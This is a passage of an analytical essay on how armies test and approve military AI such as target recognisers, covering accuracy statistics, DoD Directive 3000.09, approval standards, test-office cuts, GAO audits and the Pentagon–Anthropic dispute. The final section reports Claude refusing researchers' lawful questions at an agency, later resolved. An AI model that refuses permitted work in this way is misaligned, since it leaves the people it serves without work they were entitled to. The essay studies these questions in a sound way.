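| Drones missed their targets under jamming | Alaska, 2025 | Undiagnosed at the time | Unclear |
| More than a dozen drone boats failed | California, 2025 | Unclear from the count | Unclear |

An accurate model is useless to a unit if its server overheats, so operational testers are right to count that as a system failure. Separating hardware faults from recognition errors still helps predict later performance. A better cooling system may solve the Bolt-M's problem in every desert, but it would not help a recogniser that confuses tractors with rocket launchers.

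Hardware failures can also distort the AI's measured accuracy. If drones overheat on the hottest afternoons, the recogniser won't receive pictures distorted by shimmering air. If soldiers keep their flights short, they may try only the nearest and easiest targets. The recogniser could then be correct more often on the remaining flights than it would be in full service.

### Published recognition rates

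The most recent public test figures for Maven, the Pentagon's object-finding system, date from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks.

Chance probably doesn't explain a gap that wide. Even if the corps had based each percentage on only 50 independent objects, a difference of 24 points or more would occur by chance only about once in 100 such tests. But readers can't tell from the two percentages what counted as correct, what the weather was like, or how well analysts did when they used Maven. Without an earlier test result for the same model, they also can't tell whether testers had predicted the 60%.

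The Pentagon has had more than two years since then to improve the models, but War on the Rocks argues that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has closed, widened or reversed. The article also cites an official goal of making 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour with Maven. Identifying an object is only one step in a targeting decision, and people and other sensors may correct mistakes, so the 60% figure does not imply 400 bad decisions an hour.

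Most public evidence on how changed conditions affect AI systems comes from laboratory work, such as the earlier experiment with aircraft images. Laboratory work cannot show how much such changes affect a system in the field.

### Why wartime counts are not accuracy data

Wars produce far more cases than test ranges do. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to War on the Rocks. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. These figures show that the military relied heavily on AI, and its commanders presumably found it useful, but the figures don't measure how often the AI made mistakes.

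The public counts don't include how many answers were checked or how many of those were right, so no one can calculate a correctness rate from them. Dividing 1,000 by 13,000 would be meaningless, because the figures cover different periods, one target may need several strikes, and people may have chosen some targets without AI.

A report that an AI "generated 1,000 targets" doesn't show how accurate it was. In an invented example, an AI proposes 1,000 targets. Officers reject 200, the force strikes the other 800, and investigators later confirm that 720 of those were what the AI had said they were. The AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 72%, if all 200 rejected proposals were wrong, to 92%, if they were all right. The count also leaves out the real targets that the AI missed, so recall can't be calculated from it.

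Errors may also go unnoticed. If the AI mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher and a missile destroys it, the video shows a burning vehicle, which an analyst may record as a success. Suppose that journalists and investigators confirm ten wrong strikes out of 13,000, or 0.08%. If only one wrong strike in 20 is ever discovered, the real number is 200, or about 1.5%. The ten published cases are not enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

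Underreporting happens in peacetime too. DOT&E found that F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight. The maintenance software does not log these resets automatically and pilots have often failed to report them, so the reliability figures do not accurately reflect how unstable the systems are. If pilots leave out resets they performed themselves, armies should expect their records to miss many recognition errors that nobody noticed.

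Performance is easier to measure for a bomb aimed at a known point. The US Air Force dropped 14 of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, the test office reported that they guided accurately and worked as intended. The sample is small, but because the number of bombs dropped is public, the success rate can be estimated. With 14 successes in 14 independent trials, the true rate is above about 81% with 95% confidence.

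Field results from Ukraine would hold only for a certain range of conditions. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, told DefenseScoop that Ukrainian troops hold static positions and know roughly where the enemy is, while an American expeditionary force often would not. Users differ as well. In the Mojave, one drone took ten minutes to launch, even after a long wait for its battery to charge. Ukrainian soldiers can launch drones of the same size in under a minute, according to Sky News Arabia. Even an excellent recognition rate in Ukraine might therefore poorly predict how the same software would perform for an American unit.

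### What a proper comparison would need

To learn how well its tests had predicted the recogniser's performance, an army would have to record the model version, the conditions, the recogniser's label and the operator's decision for each case in the field. Someone other than the operator would then have to establish what the object was, for example from later photographs or from soldiers who reached the site.

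The army would have to check some objects that the recogniser did not report, as well as its alarms. Missed tanks are hard to find this way. In the earlier example of a valley with 10,000 objects, the recogniser missed five tanks among the 9,410 objects on which it raised no alarm. A random check of 500 of those objects would miss all five tanks about three times in four. Units could get better evidence of recall by flying over vehicles whose positions they already know, such as their own tanks or abandoned enemy ones, though these may be easier to detect than tanks whose crews are hiding them.

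The comparison also has to reweight the test results for the conditions in the field, as in the earlier example of the foggy valley.

Suppose a recogniser found 92% of tanks in clear air and 70% in dust, and only 10% of the test passes took place in dust. Its overall test rate was 89.8%. If half the cases in the field are dusty, the test results predict a field rate of 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 70%, or 81%. If the unit then observes 80%, the test results predicted field performance very well, even though the overall rate fell by almost ten points. If it observes 65%, more frequent dust cannot explain the 16-point shortfall from the prediction. The enemy may have new camouflage, the cameras may have deteriorated, or the tests may have been too easy.

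If the predicted 81% is treated as exact, the unit would need about 130 independent cases with known answers to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 71%, at the usual 5% significance level. An active unit could collect that many, but it would have to use people and flying time to check old detections while also looking for new ones.

Armies have good reason to keep detailed results secret, since an enemy could exploit any weakness they reveal. But an army could publish how many cases it checked, how it chose them, and whether the field rate was close to the prediction. Outsiders could then judge whether to trust the army's tests, and an enemy would learn little about where the recogniser is weak.

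## Who decides that a system may be fielded, and by what standard?

When a system falls just short of its requirement, someone outside the test team has to decide whether soldiers are better off with it than without it, and take responsibility for the decision.

### From the test report to the decision

In the United States, the milestone decision authority receives the operational test agency's report and, if the programme is under oversight, a separate one from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. For the largest programmes, federal law bars the Pentagon from going beyond a small first batch until operational testing is complete and the director has reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The director's report does not have to be favourable, however, so a system that the director considers ineffective can still enter service.

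Under the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.98, test planners must consider the time and money needed to correct faults and verify the corrections before the next decision. If a programme doesn't plan for this, the deciding authority has to make its decision based on a list of known faults and a promise to repair them.

The larger the remaining risk of an accident, the more senior the official who must accept it. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. If a fault has at least a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone over the life of one item, the risk is "high" and only the service's top acquisition official may accept it. If the chance of death is between one in 1,000 and one in a million, the risk is "serious", and an official who oversees several programmes may accept it. Programme managers may accept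 smaller risks.

This scheme requires a probability, and nobody can estimate one well for a rare software failure. For software, the standard therefore bases the amount of analysis and testing on how severe a failure would be and how much control the software has. A function that acts on its own and could kill someone requires the most.

Another official decides whether to grant authority to operate, which is permission to connect the system to a military network. Safety boards examine weapons, and lawyers check whether a new weapon is legal. Passing all these checks does not show that a recogniser is good at finding tanks, and a recogniser with excellent recall can still fail any of them.

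### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds rules for weapons that do part of the targeting themselves. An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets, once activated, without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Small changes to the drone would move it from one category to another:

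| Version of the drone | Status under the directive | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, with an operator who sends positions to artillery | Outside the directive | None |
| Armed, and attacks one tank that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Armed, and attacks a particular column of tanks that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Armed, and attacks any T-72 it finds in the valley | Autonomous | Before development and before fielding |

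The last two rows differ because the directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank.

All armed versions must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, whichever purchasing route the programme takes. The tests must include attacks on the weapon's computers and an analysis of unexpected behaviour. They must also confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it.

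The directive does not put a number on "sufficient". It calls for programmes to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. This explicitly does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would achieve that. The Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work to establish minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy, but no general threshold appears to be public.

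An autonomous weapon that needs senior review goes before three officials twice. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the one for acquisition and sustainment for the second:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
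| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The weapon, its controls and the training have been shown to allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist to test the weapon in realistic conditions | Tests assess its performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly, and someone monitors for changes in conditions, data and use |
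| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The director of testing is not one of the three officials, but the director's office sits on the working group that supports them. Before a weapon is fielded, the officials verify that the tests assess its reliability. The directive does not set a required level of reliability, so the officials have to set one themselves.

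#### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging objects such as missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

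The two defensive exemptions make sense for a ship's gun that has seconds to shoot down a missile, but they do not cover a weapon that selects people as targets. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing rules, and the under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the purchasing rules require programmes to document why an exemption applies.

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the approval no longer covers it.

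In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The testing rules and the duty to carry out a legal review appear elsewhere in the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply. A waiver therefore removes the second check, by people outside the programme, on whether the testing was good enough for that weapon.

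The public cannot tell how often any of this happens. A department spokesperson declined in 2023 to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still saying little.

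Congress receives a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, due through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The 2026 defence act added legal reviews to that report and addressed notification of waivers, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

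#### The overdue update

The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires a yearly review of the directive. The first update was due by 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published it, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use. If the Pentagon has changed the directive without publishing the new version, the law still requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain why it made the change.

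A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a rushed revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Others want the update to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A language model that ranks targets for a staff officer is not a weapon under the directive, however much it influences what the artillery hits. The CSIS proposal would bring such models under the directive, but it would also give three busy officials far more systems to review. Congress may also act, since drafts of the 2027 defence act include provisions on autonomous weapons policy, according to LawAI.

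### Why 95% can be enough for one job and not another

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 specifies what to measure, but each system's requirements set the pass mark. LawAI reports that the defence act for 2026 called for a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. A framework could make scores easier to compare, but a single pass mark for every system would be a mistake.

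Suppose the recogniser has a recall and a specificity of 95%, so it correctly labels 95% of tanks and 95% of everything else. An intelligence unit wants to use it to sort 10,000 photographs so that analysts see the likely tanks first. The analysts will still look at every photograph by the end of the day. The recogniser puts about 500 photographs in the wrong pile. Moving them at 30 seconds each takes just over four hours, while sorting all 10,000 by hand at five seconds each would take almost 14. The worst likely result of an error is that an analyst sees a tank some hours late, so 95% is good enough unless those hours matter.

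Suppose the army puts the same recogniser in a drone that attacks whatever it labels as a tank. The drone flies along a road with ten tanks and 190 civilian vehicles. On average, it attacks 9.5 tanks and 9.5 civilian vehicles, so half its attacks hit civilians. Nobody can undo those attacks the way they could re-sort a misfiled photograph. The army should not field the drone on that road.

### Three ways to set a pass mark

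#### Match the current method

An army could require a new system to do at least as well as whatever it replaces. This standard is easy to defend, because soldiers should be no worse off. It also stops an army from demanding perfection of a machine while accepting mistakes from a tired human spotter. In the photograph example, if analysts sort 94% of the pictures correctly by hand, the recogniser passes.

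The army first has to know how good the current method is, which it may never have measured. Showing that two methods are about equally good also takes many trials. Suppose spotters and the recogniser are both right 90% of the time, and the army will accept a recogniser up to five percentage points worse. The army would then need about 450 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the recogniser is within that margin. Halving the margin would take about four times as many trials.

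The margin can also add up over time. If each new system may be five points worse than the last, three replacements could take the army from 90% to 75% without any system failing its test. Comparing every new system with the original method prevents this.

A recogniser with the same error rate as a human spotter can still cause more harm in total, because it can check more vehicles. A spotter who checks 50 vehicles a day with 90% accuracy makes five errors, while a recogniser that checks 5,000 with the same accuracy makes 500. Every copy of a recogniser will also misclassify the same tractor as a rocket launcher, whereas people tend to make different mistakes from one another.

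#### Limit the expected harm

An army could instead decide how much harm it will accept and work backwards. For wrongful attacks by the armed drone,

expected wrong attacks per mission = *n* × *f* × *m*

where *n* is the number of vehicles that are not targets, *f* is the share of them that the recogniser labels as tanks, and *m* is the share of those errors that nobody stops. On the road, this is 190 × 5% × 100%, or 9.5. With an operator who catches 80% of the errors, it falls to 1.9.

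If the authority will accept no more than one wrong attack in 100 missions, the recogniser can mislabel only about one civilian vehicle in 19,000 when there is no operator. To demonstrate that rate by the zero-failure rule, testers would need about 57,000 passes over civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

The army could also reach 0.01 without improving the recogniser. If it used the drone only where it expected an average of 0.2 civilian vehicles per mission, the result would be 0.2 × 5% = 0.01. The weapon's safety would then depend on how well the army knows where civilians are, which trials of the recogniser don't measure.

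An average can also hide the case that people care about most. If 999 missions in 1,000 met no civilian vehicles and one met a convoy of 200 cars carrying refugees, the average would be 0.2 vehicles per mission. The drone would stay within the limit and still attack about ten of those cars in a single flight. An authority that uses expected harm therefore needs a separate limit on harm in the worst plausible mission.

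The method's great advantage over the others is that it forces officials to write down how serious they think an error would be. They may dislike doing so when errors could kill people, but any pass mark implies some judgment of how serious errors are.

#### Require a minimum in every condition

The third approach requires the system to reach a minimum, such as 90%, in each listed condition, regardless of its average. This suits war, because an enemy who finds the weakest condition will try to create it.

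Testing each condition separately is also expensive, and an army that does it carelessly will reject good systems. If there are 12 conditions and testers require 29 trials without a failure in each, a recogniser that is 99% reliable everywhere has to succeed 348 times in a row, and has about a 3% chance of doing so. If testers instead run 76 trials in each condition, 912 in all, and allow up to three failures in each, the same recogniser has about a 92% chance of passing in all 12. A recogniser that is only 90% reliable in one condition has less than a 5% chance of passing.

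The result also depends on who writes the list of conditions, since a recogniser that passes in "fog" may fail if thick fog is listed separately.

None of the three is enough for a weapon alone. The harm limit is the best way to choose the number, because it is the only one that accounts for what the system will do with its answers. The army should then require the system to meet that number in every condition that the enemy can create or the unit cannot avoid. Comparison with the current method is still useful at the end, because a system can meet a harm limit and still do the job worse than the soldiers it would replace. For the photograph sorter, that comparison is probably all the army needs.

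### Refusal, limits, interim approval and full approval

An authority has options besides approving or refusing a system. If an autonomous weapon fails senior review, the flow chart in the Department of Defense directive ends with an instruction not to develop or field it. Refusal makes sense when the system fails in conditions the unit cannot avoid, or when nobody knows where it works.

If the system works well in some conditions, the authority can approve it for those alone. The recogniser, for example, might enter service only for use in daylight and on open ground. A unit must be able to follow these limits in practice. It can follow "not in fog" if the drone measures visibility, but "not against unfamiliar camouflage" would require the operator to notice what the recogniser missed.

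Interim approval limits time or quantity instead. Suppose the drone has completed 299 flights without a serious failure, which shows with 95% confidence that its rate of such failures is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a trial period of 100 flights would produce one serious failure on average, and 50,000 flights in full service would produce 500. The authority could reasonably approve the trial but not full service on the same evidence. The approval should have an end date and state what further results are needed to extend it, since a unit that depends on the drone will press for renewal whatever the results.

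Full approval allows routine use across the whole operating envelope. It does not extend the envelope, and it still assumes that someone is watching for changes.

That assumption is doubtful for some current projects. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Officials on four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Some of the projects were at an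 early stage, so the answers may improve. But without monitoring, an authority that grants a limited or interim approval has no way to learn that it should withdraw the approval.

There is also pressure to treat combat use as the test. In a letter of 19 October, two officials leading the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare effort promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat results are valuable evidence for a decision to buy more of a weapon, but they cannot support the first decision to field it, because under the directive any operational use, even of a prototype, counts as fielding. An autonomous weapon that needs senior approval must have it, or a waiver, before it is used in combat.

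### The counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for equipment that detects, jams or shoots down drones. Many of these weapons are exempt from the directive's senior reviews. For example, one exemption covers a supervised gun that protects an occupied base from a swarm of drones. For exempt weapons, the main obstacles to fielding are the ordinary safety, security and legal approvals, which the memorandum changes.

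Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and weigh it alongside the risk of using the equipment. ExecutiveGov describes the other main rules:

- If another service or agency has already cleared a component, configuration or use, or has test results for it, officials must use that documentation to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat.
- The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
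- If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues.
- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- If an approving official does not respond within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify Hegseth's office.

Reusing test data makes sense when the earlier test resembles the new use. If the Navy has fired a gun at 500 small drones, the Army learns little by firing the same gun at 500 more. JIATF-401, the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, adopted standard test guidelines in March, which should make it easier for the services to use each other's results.

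However, conditions can differ even when two services face "the same threat". A radar that spots a small drone over a desert may lose it among city buildings, and drones that had passed tests elsewhere broke down in Hawaii's salty air. An official who receives another service's results should compare the test site with the place where the system will be used, factor by factor, and ask for trials in any conditions the earlier tests did not cover. A few extra trials would often be enough, and an interim approval could allow the system to be used until they are finished.

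The memorandum also makes refusing a request harder than approving one. An official who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, while the published accounts describe no such duty for an official who approves. This may correct an old bias toward delay, since officials have rarely had to answer for equipment that arrived too late. But it could also lead an official with doubtful test results to approve a system because that is easier than explaining a refusal. Requiring a short written reason for approvals too would take little effort and leave a record for anyone investigating a later accident.

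The memorandum does not change the rules on when units may use counter-drone equipment, and does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, according to the announcement that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it removed references to a deputy general counsel for a group of programmes that includes unmanned systems. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The correction also dropped a line under which the deputy would have helped coordinate a fielding review. Under the new text, officials are to record any delay or denial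 as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The changes Vincent describes concern who handles the legal work and do not alter how much test evidence an approval needs.

### British policy and the legal review of weapons

Britain's main rulebook for defence AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers the Ministry of Defence's AI from office software to weapons. A model that ranks targets for a staff officer therefore falls under the British policy but outside the American Directive 3000.09, which is about weapons. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their system, and riskier projects go to more senior people.

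The British rules, like the American ones, set no general correctness rate. The two countries differ more in how they argue that a system is safe. British defence programmes write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. They must also reduce risks to people until the burden of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The recogniser's team could not simply report that the system met 90%. It would have to explain why an easy improvement, such as hiding the label until the operator has looked at the picture, was not worth making. This is more demanding than a fixed pass mark when improvements are easy, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever reads the argument.

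Britain also has a treaty duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts the weapon, so one review at the end is not enough. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Directive 3000.09 requires such reviews for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including when a service modifies one.

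Reviewers can judge a new rifle largely from its design, but they can learn much less from the design of a weapon with a learned recogniser. The law prohibits weapons that a force cannot direct at a specific military target, and only trials can show how often the recogniser mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher. Reviewers need the results for each condition, because a drone that would be very hard to justify on a busy road, where it hits as many civilian vehicles as tanks, might be lawful against a tank formation in empty desert. They may then set limits on the weapon's use, much like those a tester would draw from the operating envelope.

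The same dependence on test data affects the Pentagon's 10-day target for reviewing counter-drone weapons. Ten days may be enough for a jammer that closely resembles one already in service, but for a gun that aims itself, the lawyers first need to know how well it distinguishes a drone from a light aircraft. The 10 days start only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so they can still insist on those test results if they are willing to cause a delay.

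Article 36 does not require a particular method, a minimum amount of testing, an outside check or publication of the reviews, and most states keep theirs secret. States also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". If a government decides that it is not, a target-ranking model can enter service without a weapons review, even though officers will act on its list, including its errors.

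## How much testing is enough when delay is also dangerous?

An authority that sends a system back for more trials also risks soldiers' lives. If the tank recogniser would help a unit avoid ambushes, the unit drives without it for as long as testing continues. The Pentagon has made this argument central to its AI policy since January 2026. Two former heads of its test office reply that skipping tests will lead to deaths and may even slow the adoption of new weapons.

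### The case for fielding sooner

The Department of War (2026) argued for speed in its AI strategy, a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. The department described military AI as a race and told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means AI that does not behave quite as its users intend.

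People die when equipment arrives late, but nobody traces those deaths to the official who asked for another test. Use in the field also shows how a system handles things a test range can't include, such as camouflage the enemy invents after the test. The strategy therefore calls for measuring success by continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators in days instead of years and updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt. Software makes this plausible because an army can send a corrected program to every drone overnight, whereas replacing a weak part in every aircraft can take years.

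If a vendor of commercial AI replaces its model every three months, a year-long test ends with results about a version that nobody uses any more. Under the strategy, new models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and this is a primary criterion for buying them. The rule at least keeps soldiers from working with models that are a year out of date.

To meet such deadlines, the strategy orders officials to eliminate "blockers", including test and evaluation, security approvals, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Federal law still requires operational testing of the largest weapons programmes, but the requirement that testers keep an independent dataset for AI comes from a department manual, so the board could apparently waive it. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats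 barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*.

Some of these barriers needed to be removed. War on the Rocks, which is otherwise critical of the strategy, calls their removal long overdue and reports that a single security approval can take 12 to 18 months. That delay has little to do with testing whether a model gives correct answers.

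The strategy is weakest on how to judge whether fast fielding has worked. It requires measurements of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, but sets no target for how often a system must be right. It also calls for first demonstrations of its seven priority projects within six months. War on the Rocks reports that the department missed that deadline and made no statement about the projects' status.

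### The case for independent testing

Schmidt and Guertin were the two most recent directors of operational testing when they wrote *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025). They want the military to adopt AI quickly and agree that testing has to change. Their main worry is false confidence, because a system can look ready in a demonstration or a contractor's report when it isn't. They write that independent tests have repeatedly found critical flaws that others missed. They give no examples, but the test office's ten-year record, in which only about half of the systems were fully effective, supports them.

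They also point out that new weapons depend on one another. A drone that works well alone may be unable to connect through a particular network when the enemy jams it, leaving the artillery that relies on the drone without a target. A company that tests only its own product is unlikely to find this fault.

Their most interesting argument is that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon whose limits they don't know. War on the Rocks makes the same point about the 30-day rule. The West Point experiment provides some evidence for this, since cadets followed an adviser's suggestions more often after hearing that it had been tested extensively. But commanders in the Iran campaign used Claude and Maven heavily, although the latest public accuracy figures for Maven were two years old. Unless they had seen newer results in private, which is possible, the campaign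 suggests that a force under pressure will adopt a useful tool without waiting for proof, and that trusting it too much is a greater danger than trusting it too little.

### The cuts at the test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by citing an internal review, which found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons, and expected savings of more than $300 million a year. The order does not name the functions. Some duplication is plausible, since the services' own agencies run the tests.

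Estimates of the cut differ because they start from different staff counts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) lists 94 people in the office, so a staff of 45 meant a loss of about half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Going from 106 civilians to 30 is a loss of 72%.

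In the first half of 2026, the GAO examined the effects of the cuts. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Programmes left the list because they had finished testing, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, or because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Staffing recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two before the cuts to almost four afterwards. Staff told the auditors they had taken on programmes outside their expertise. One of the two directorates the office closed had handled emerging technologies.

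The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months (GAO, 2026). Staff feared that the services would use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid tests that the law requires for other programmes. The office's list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route.

The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify a case where this had happened. That is only mildly reassuring, because the office that would find such a case now looks at fewer programmes. The public is also less likely to hear about one because the office withdrew its annual reports from its website. A Pentagon official said it did so because adversaries could use AI to compile American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight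 concerns* (2026).

### What the auditors found

Testing can be a "blocker" only if it causes delay, and the GAO had examined that question before the strategy appeared. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies and reviewed documents from eight weapons programmes. In the United States, 79 major weapons programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing. The GAO compares testing to a canary in a coal mine because it reveals that many programmes began with unrealistic promises.

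In November 2025 the department and the Navy complained that the GAO's draft report unfairly blamed testing for delays, and the GAO clarified that the causes included technical problems that programmes discover late. Two months later, the AI strategy included testing in its list of blockers.

The report found that programmes involve testers too late. Officials from nearly half of the eight programmes said they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the system. Air Force testers said getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Testers have also traditionally waited to share their findings until they had signed a final report, so engineers started repairs later than they could have.

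The GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly to write four practices into policy: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital copies of the weapon, and collecting users' opinions throughout. The department agreed with seven and partly with five. The Navy rejected one that called for written agreements on continuous user feedback, because its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators. The report looked at eight selected programmes, which cannot represent the whole department, and it covers weapons in general, not AI in particular.

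GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers AI directly but has a similarly small sample. Officials on three of the ten projects surveyed did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously, while officials on the other seven expected monitoring. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February. The ten projects were not a random sample, and the GAO warns that the results cannot show how widespread the problems are, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Even if the sample had been random, three out of ten would put the share of such projects anywhere from 7% to 65%. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it cannot show what the January strategy changed.

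The findings about staff do not depend on that sample. By February 2026, the division in charge of responsible AI, the department's term for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems, had filled three of its ten posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished in April. A council meant to solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025, partly because the staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

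The GAO recommended giving the council a charter and acting on staffing. The department agreed with both recommendations, but its officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. KJZZ reported that the department had carried out neither recommendation by 22 October. The number of companies approved to supply frontier models on the most highly classified networks had risen from one to eight in May. War on the Rocks concludes that no office in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale now needed.

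### The Anthropic dispute

The disagreement over readiness has also reached the courts. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses" and that Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability. In a public statement in February 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, though such weapons might one day be necessary.

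The department responded with a different worry about reliability, that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars its products from defence contracts. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's assertion that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the problems with refusals.

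Testers could measure both kinds of failure. If a model received 2,995 lawful requests of the kind a unit will make and refused none, testers could be 95% confident that its refusal rate is below 0.1%. The company could still object to a later operation, so the contract has to cover that. Amodei's claim is harder to test in general because each weapon would need its own trials. Neither side appears to have published trials that would settle whether it is right.

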